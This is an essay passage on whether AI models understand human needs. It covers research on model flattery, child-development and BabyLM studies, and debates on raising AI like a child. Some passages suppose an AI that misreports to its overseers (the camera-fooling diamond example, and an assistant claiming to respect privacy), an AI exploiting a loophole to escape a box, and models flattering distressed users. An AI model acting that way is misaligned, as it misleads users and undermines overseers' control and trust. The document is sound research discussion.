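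Cheng and colleagues also asked people what reply they would expect to the same question from an AI and from another person. People expected objective information more often from the AI. Someone who asks a friend "did I mess up?" may want comfort, but someone who asks a machine more often wants to know whether they did. The models replied as a friend would because they had learned from conversations between people, so this mistake comes from their human background rather than from the lack of one.

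A model's guesses about what users want depend on what it has learned about them. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that one model's guesses mentioned a search for validation in 27% of cases, but in only 10 to 17% after researchers gave it various descriptions of AI users. The paper also cites a correlation of 0.62, found by Cheng and colleagues, between how strongly a model assumed users were seeking emotional support and how much its replies validated them. This correlation disappeared in the version that had learned to see AI users as antisocial. Wrong guesses about users are therefore one cause of flattery, but probably not the only one.

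Training can make models better or worse at telling needs from requests. Cheng, Yu and colleagues found that the human preference data developers use in training favors flattery, and the participants in the quarrel experiments would have rewarded it too. But training on preferences helped in the one small open model, OLMo-2, that Ariel and Laban followed through its training. When people were distressed and also faced a hard fact, the model gave comfort in place of help 52% of the time, both before and after it trained on example answers. After it trained on which of two answers was better, the rate fell to 14%. In a separate experiment, Ariel and Laban found that adding social pressure to a request raised flattery by 49 to 66 percentage points but barely changed how often comfort replaced help, which depended more on how complex the task was. This suggests that models flatter mainly in response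 to the person, and that they offer empty comfort more because they fail to work out what to do.

Asking a model to judge as an outsider isn't a perfect test either, because the change of viewpoint can alter what it understands. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) found that a few models rated a distressing situation as less unpleasant and less unfair when it happened to "a person" than when they had to imagine being that person. A model judging the widower's case as an outsider might be more honest about his daughter but less alert to his pain. The most direct test would be to ask a model what someone needs, first in conversation with that person and then as an outsider, but none of these experiments did this.

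### What the widower can expect

Suppose the assistant runs on one of the better current models. If the widower asks what a man needs in the first weeks after his wife's death, it will probably give a sensible answer about sleep, food and company, and add that people grieve differently. If he gives it a task that a plain fact makes impossible, such as claiming a benefit after the deadline, it will probably tell him so.

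After his daughter has gone back to her hotel, he is more likely to ask, "She only came because she felt she had to. Was I wrong to send her away?" The assistant has only his word for her motive and may well accept it. It may also assume that he wants reassurance and tell him that he did what was right for him. He would probably like the answer, trust the assistant more and feel less inclined to call the hotel. If his daughter told the same assistant her side that evening, it might tell her that she had done nothing wrong either. Its makers could have it consider how the evening looked to her before it answers him, which would probably help, based on the evidence so far.

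Needs are harder to recognize when the person doesn't ask for help. Suppose a man has given an assistant an order, and by the third week of the assistant carrying it out, he has stopped cooking. The tests all start from a question or a story that someone has chosen to tell, so they give little idea whether a model would connect his empty fridge with his failure to answer the door and say something.

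## Would raising a machine like a child be enough?

A granddaughter who had grown up in the widower's house would probably understand what the empty fridge meant, because she would have eaten at his table for years and would know that he cooks when he is well. If people recognise one another's needs through a shared background, an obvious remedy is to raise a machine among people so that it gains that background too.

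### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) proposed the idea partly because he wanted a faster way to program a machine that could pass for a person in conversation. He estimated that sixty people writing code at his own speed would need fifty years to program one directly, provided they never threw anything away. He reasoned that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so programmers could write only the child's mind and leave the rest to teachers. He hoped this would be easy because a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If the first attempt learned badly, the programmers would change it and try again. This would resemble evolution but go faster, because an experimenter who traced the cause of a weakness could think of a remedy.

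Turing knew a machine couldn't be raised exactly like a human child. A machine without legs could not go out to fill the coal scuttle, and the other children at school would make fun of it. He thought legs and eyes were inessential as long as teacher and pupil could communicate in both directions, and he cited the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. For the same reason, he thought rewards and punishments could only be part of the teaching. A pupil who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. He had taught a simple child machine a few things himself, but considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

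### What children start with

Later research on infants suggests that they know a good deal at birth or within a few months. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, call this early knowledge "start-up software", which covers number, space, physical objects and other people's minds. By two months, infants expect objects to persist, to move along continuous paths and not to pass through one another. They also come to expect people to have goals and to pursue them efficiently.

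Lake and colleagues used the video game Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo, to show how much prior knowledge helps. One of the better networks of the time, which learned by trial and reward, reached less than 3.5% of a professional player's score after two hours of play and about 46% after 231 hours. Two of the researchers watched an expert for two minutes and matched the professional after at most 20 minutes of practice. People can also adopt a new goal immediately, such as beating a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing him. The researchers took no position on whether the knowledge that makes this possible is inborn. Even if children learn it, they do so long before they first play a video game or meet a grieving grandfather.

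In *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024), the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that babies are born with six working systems of "core knowledge". They deal with places, objects, number, geometry, agents (who act for a purpose) and social beings (who share experiences and form lasting relationships). In one experiment, four-month-olds watched a rod move back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. The experimenters then removed the block and showed either a whole rod or two short pieces. Infants tend to look longer at what is new to them, and they looked longer at the two pieces, so they had apparently assumed that the rod was whole. They made no such assumption when the rod stayed still. Newly hatched chicks also represent objects as solid and lasting.

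An older experiment that Spelke describes illustrates how an animal's starting point can outweigh its experience. Eleanor Gibson and her colleagues raised cats in the dark, then put them on a platform with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. Invisible glass made both sides safe. At first the cats walked on both. As their sight improved, they began to avoid the deep side, although nothing bad had ever happened there.

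The origins of core knowledge remain in dispute, and were among the subjects of 25 commentaries that Spelke answered in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* (2024). If she is right that core knowledge is innate, a machine would need some built-in knowledge to learn from its upbringing as a child does. But she also thinks that animals are more likely to share our most important abstract concepts than our particular sensations, because those concepts are useful wherever an animal can live. A machine might therefore arrive at them in its own way. But these concepts are not enough to understand human needs, since chicks have some of them and lack that understanding.

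### Learning from what children see and hear

Researchers can test part of Turing's idea by training a network on recordings from a child's point of view. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera that a child called Sam wore on and off between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video contained over 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances, according to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*. The network had little built-in knowledge. Training brought its representations of frames and words closer together when those frames and words occurred at the same time. If people tended to talk about a ball when one was in view, the network could learn what "ball" meant.

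The network learned many of the words for things in Sam's everyday life and could apply them to new pictures. It learned them from about 1% of the child's waking hours, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Teaching AI to learn language like a human child* (2024). But Anna Mao notes in a summary for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics that it had trouble naming objects in unfamiliar scenes. Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, had argued for start-up software in 2016. He told Scientific American that current models can generalise in meaningful ways from less input than they get.

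Later projects use video from more children, and more of it. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extends the work to three children and uses automatic transcription to get seven times as much training data. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) uses 138 hours of clips with speech, selected from 478 hours of recordings of three children. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) uses 863 hours from 31 children, which is less than one toddler spends awake in three months.

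*Objects Before Words* (2026) tests whether a built-in mechanism helps. Its network starts with a tendency to divide each scene into objects and follow them for a short time, so it can link a word to something that appeared just before or after someone said it. This made it 2.6 percentage points more accurate than Vong and colleagues' network at matching words to pictures. The gain is small, but naming objects may be what a general learner does best without help. A built-in sense of agents or social beings might help more with understanding people.

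Even a complete recording would leave out much of a childhood. A camera can record a parent asking whether the child is hungry, but not the child's hunger. Sam also chose where to look, reached for things and could cry until someone came, while the network only received the resulting pictures and words.

Other researchers limit how much text a model learns from. In the BabyLM contests, which began in 2023, entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. One test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs such as "the neighbours bring casseroles" and "the neighbours brings casseroles". Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon report in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) that the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual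 adults score about 90%. By the age of five, children have heard roughly 50 million words and process grammar much as adults do.

The models did much worse on some rules that children learn from very few clear examples. To turn "The man who is at the door is cold" into a question, a child moves the second "is" to the front. Moving the first "is" works for most simple sentences, but here it would produce "Is the man who at the door is cold?" Models trained on transcripts of conversations with children failed to follow the children's rule. They had received sentences similar to those children hear but generalised from them differently. A machine scolded for not sharing biscuits might likewise learn a different lesson from the one a child would.

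Speech addressed to children gave no consistent advantage either. One kind of model got the same grammar score after training on 4.3 million words of conversations with children as after training on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children may respond to something the models can't detect, such as whether the speaker is their caregiver. In Spelke's terms, the children may be using their knowledge of social beings.

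The models also did poorly on the tests that came closest to measuring whether they understood people. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) included questions about common sense and conversation on which the models scored below 60%, when guessing would give 50%. The paper also describes research in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when someone broke an unspoken rule of conversation, such as by saying too little or something irrelevant.

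The 2025 contest also allowed a model to learn from a teacher. In the winning entry of this kind, the model completed stories and a larger model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that such methods did not yet work as well as training on human text. But Turing had wanted a teacher who could explain as well as give marks. The fourth contest, announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), adds Dutch and Chinese.

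### The same home for a different mind

Scott Viteri, who writes about AI alignment, thinks a full upbringing could achieve much more. In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, he imagines an AI with a childhood like a human one in every way that matters, including a loving mother and other children to play with. He thinks this AI would not become an alien mind, though he expects most alignment researchers to predict that it would. He argues that training matters more than design for a sufficiently capable AI. For example, the best way to predict what a language model will write about ancient Rome is to read about Rome, not to study the network's connections.

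Like Cannell, Viteri expects capable minds to form similar concepts. Since values are made of concepts, he expects values to converge too. To invent modern AI, octopuses would first have to build computers and a world economy, which requires cooperation on a huge scale. He thinks they would have reasonably human values by then.

The argument about values is weaker than the one about concepts. Viteri acknowledges that a civilisation devoted to making paperclips might also cooperate well, and he leaves the link between cooperation and human values for later work. He also doubts that the pressure to cooperate would act on AI soon enough, since an AI could become powerful before it became wise, and one day "look back on its teenage years where it killed people with regret". He therefore wants alignment researchers to act as good parents.

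Yudkowsky and Soares don't think good parenting would be enough. In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, also from their book's online supplement, they argue that the way a child responds to kindness, or to a lecture on the golden rule, is a product of the human brain, so an AI in the same kindergarten would respond differently. They recall the Soviet attempt to produce a perfectly selfless "New Soviet Man", which failed because human nature persisted. The comparison only partly supports their case. Developers can directly change the connections in a network, which Soviet teachers couldn't do with their pupils' brains, so a machine's nature may be easier to reshape. The teachers did, however, have the advantage of knowing roughly what kind of mind they were teaching.

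In a discussion with Viteri, Steven Byrnes made the same objection. Suppose someone puts a version of the chess program AlphaZero in a loving family's home. It finds a chess set and plays against itself for ten years. It has had the same home a child would have, but has learned only which chess positions are good. Byrnes pointed out that most children play with one another because they want to, and that this desire comes from their brains. Viteri conceded that programmers would have to put something in. He thought they could do this with little intervention, by setting up how the AI interacts with its surroundings instead of writing down what is right and wrong.

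Byrnes also considers an AI that learns by predicting what people around it will do and say. It would say "I'm hungry" when other people would, whatever its own state. If its makers gave it an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal, because its own hunger wouldn't help it predict anyone else's words. Byrnes concludes that such an AI would not have a human-like childhood. But an assistant needs to know when the widower is hungry, so it should learn the signs of other people's hunger. A machine might still learn what the people in a household need, even if it could not grow up as a child does.

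### Social instincts and care

Even a person with a normal upbringing may not care about others. Byrnes noted in the same discussion that some children are psychopathic. The swindler who understands the widower without caring about him could have grown up with affectionate parents. A developer who perfectly copied the swindler's upbringing might get a machine that also understands people without caring about them.

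Byrnes has therefore proposed finding out which inborn drives make most people care about one another, and building something like them into a machine. Researchers gave simulated agents a very simple drive of this kind by adding a partner's hunger to each agent's own, and the agents shared food. A real social instinct is more complicated because it must somehow pick out the right people, even though genes can't contain a description of any particular person.

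A simple cue might be enough if experience supplies the rest. Sotala (2015), in *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts*, gives the example of incest avoidance, which seems to begin with a lack of sexual interest in the people one grew up with. The instinct supplies the rule, and childhood determines whom it applies to. If caring for others works similarly, a machine would need both the instinct and a suitable upbringing. Its makers would also have to choose which human traits to give it. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that cruelty is as human as kindness, and an assistant that could feel jealous might not want the widower's daughter to visit.

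In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik says she thinks AI researchers should learn from the people who raise children. She points out that every generation has had to produce intelligent, independent beings who share its values but can also change or reject them. Parents, grandparents and teachers pass on what they value while giving children a protected place to try out alternatives. A father caring for a helpless baby extends his own interests to include the baby's, whereas theories of morality often explain cooperation as a bargain in which people trade off their interests. He also tries to turn someone who can't make decisions into someone who can. Gopnik suggests that people may one day have to care for intelligent machines in this way and help them form goals of their own.

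Her description of care also fits what the widower needs from his assistant, which should help him without taking over his life. But raising a machine this way would carry a risk parents don't face. A son who rejects his parents' values has about as much power as anyone else, and other families have raised their children differently. If one AI system ran in a million homes and rejected the values of the people who had trained it, the change would affect all those homes at once.

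### When the concepts change

An AI might also keep the values its teachers gave it but come to understand them through different concepts. Sotala (2015), in *The Problem of Alien Concepts*, illustrates this with creatures living in Flatland, a world with only two dimensions. Suppose they have drawn a rectangle and forbidden anyone to enter it. Then they discover height. The ban might now extend upwards without limit, stop at a certain height or apply only at ground level. If *A* is the rectangle, *z* is height and *h* is any height above the ground, the forbidden region could be:

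- *A* at every value of *z*
- *A* for *z* from 0 to *h*
- *A* only where *z* = 0

All three agree on every case the creatures had considered, because *z* had always been 0. More examples from the flat world wouldn't help the creatures choose among them.

Sotala worried that an AI trained to stay in a box might learn quantum physics and find a way out that broke none of its rules as it now understood them. Landowners faced the same problem when people invented aeroplanes. Until then, nobody had needed to settle whether owning a field included the air high above it. Courts and legislatures eventually limited ownership to a certain height.

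Suppose a widower tells his AI assistant that nobody may look into his bedroom. The assistant later learns to tell from the electricity meter whether he is asleep or awake with the lamp on. It hasn't looked into the room, but it knows much of what it would have seen. The widower was thinking of doors and windows when he made the rule, so the rule doesn't settle whether the assistant may tell his nurse.

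Sotala proposes an answer in *What are concepts for*, which describes concepts as tools that a learner develops to obtain rewards. People also come to value some things for their own sake after those things have brought rewards, as when a child whose parents praised her for sharing goes on sharing without praise. So when a new dimension appears, the learner can extend the old concept in the way that best serves what it already values. For example, letting aeroplanes fly high over private land did landowners no harm, while requiring every owner's permission would have made flying almost impossible.

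The girl who shared juice by filling two different glasses to the same height could use this method. Once she understood volume, she would probably decide that a fair share meant an equal volume, because she had wanted her brother to have as much to drink as she did. The assistant could likewise ask why the widower didn't want anyone looking into his room. If he was protecting his privacy, the rule should cover the meter readings too, but it wouldn't have to if he only disliked the door opening at night.

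Sotala called his ideas "very preliminary and probably wrong", and readers found several difficulties. One objected that programmers would have to specify the AI's initial values while its model of the world was still poor, yet those values must remain right after it became far more intelligent. Sotala agreed that this was a key problem. The same reader warned that the AI must earn rewards only for what it believes has really happened, since otherwise it could satisfy itself by imagining a good outcome. Another reader doubted that rewards explain most concepts, since many may form because things occur together. People may also extend the same concept differently. Sotala expected, for example, that some landowners had cared more about controlling the air above their land than about other people's convenience.

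Sotala also compared the AI to a physicist who learns that location is not fundamental in quantum mechanics. She doesn't start jumping out of windows or stop eating, because she will still get hungry however she describes the world. An AI has no hunger to keep it using its concepts in their ordinary sense. He suggested that its makers could tie its rewards to the older model of the world, so that it would gain nothing by redefining what counts as being in the box.

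In the discussion of his post, Sotala said that he had been imagining something like a childhood for the AI. Programmers would gradually increase its intelligence and power while telling it which of its actions were good or bad, and might even start it in a humanlike body. One drawback he saw was that there might be no time for a long childhood if AI suddenly became much more capable. Another was that the AI would take on its programmers' values, which other people might not share.

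Stuart Armstrong discussed this problem in 2020, calling it "model splintering". He wanted an AI to detect when its concepts didn't fit a new situation, and then become more cautious or ask people for guidance. The widower's assistant, for example, could ask him about the meter.

Asking works only if people can judge the answer. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined an AI that guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. The people train it to tell them whether the diamond is safe, using cases they can check. It might learn to report what it knows, or what a person watching the screen would believe. These answers differ only when something fools the people, such as a thief who fakes the picture, and then the people would reward the wrong answer. The researchers considered many ways to train the AI to report what it knows, and found a way each could fail. Similarly,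 the widower's assistant might have learned to answer that it was respecting his privacy whenever the bedroom door had stayed shut.
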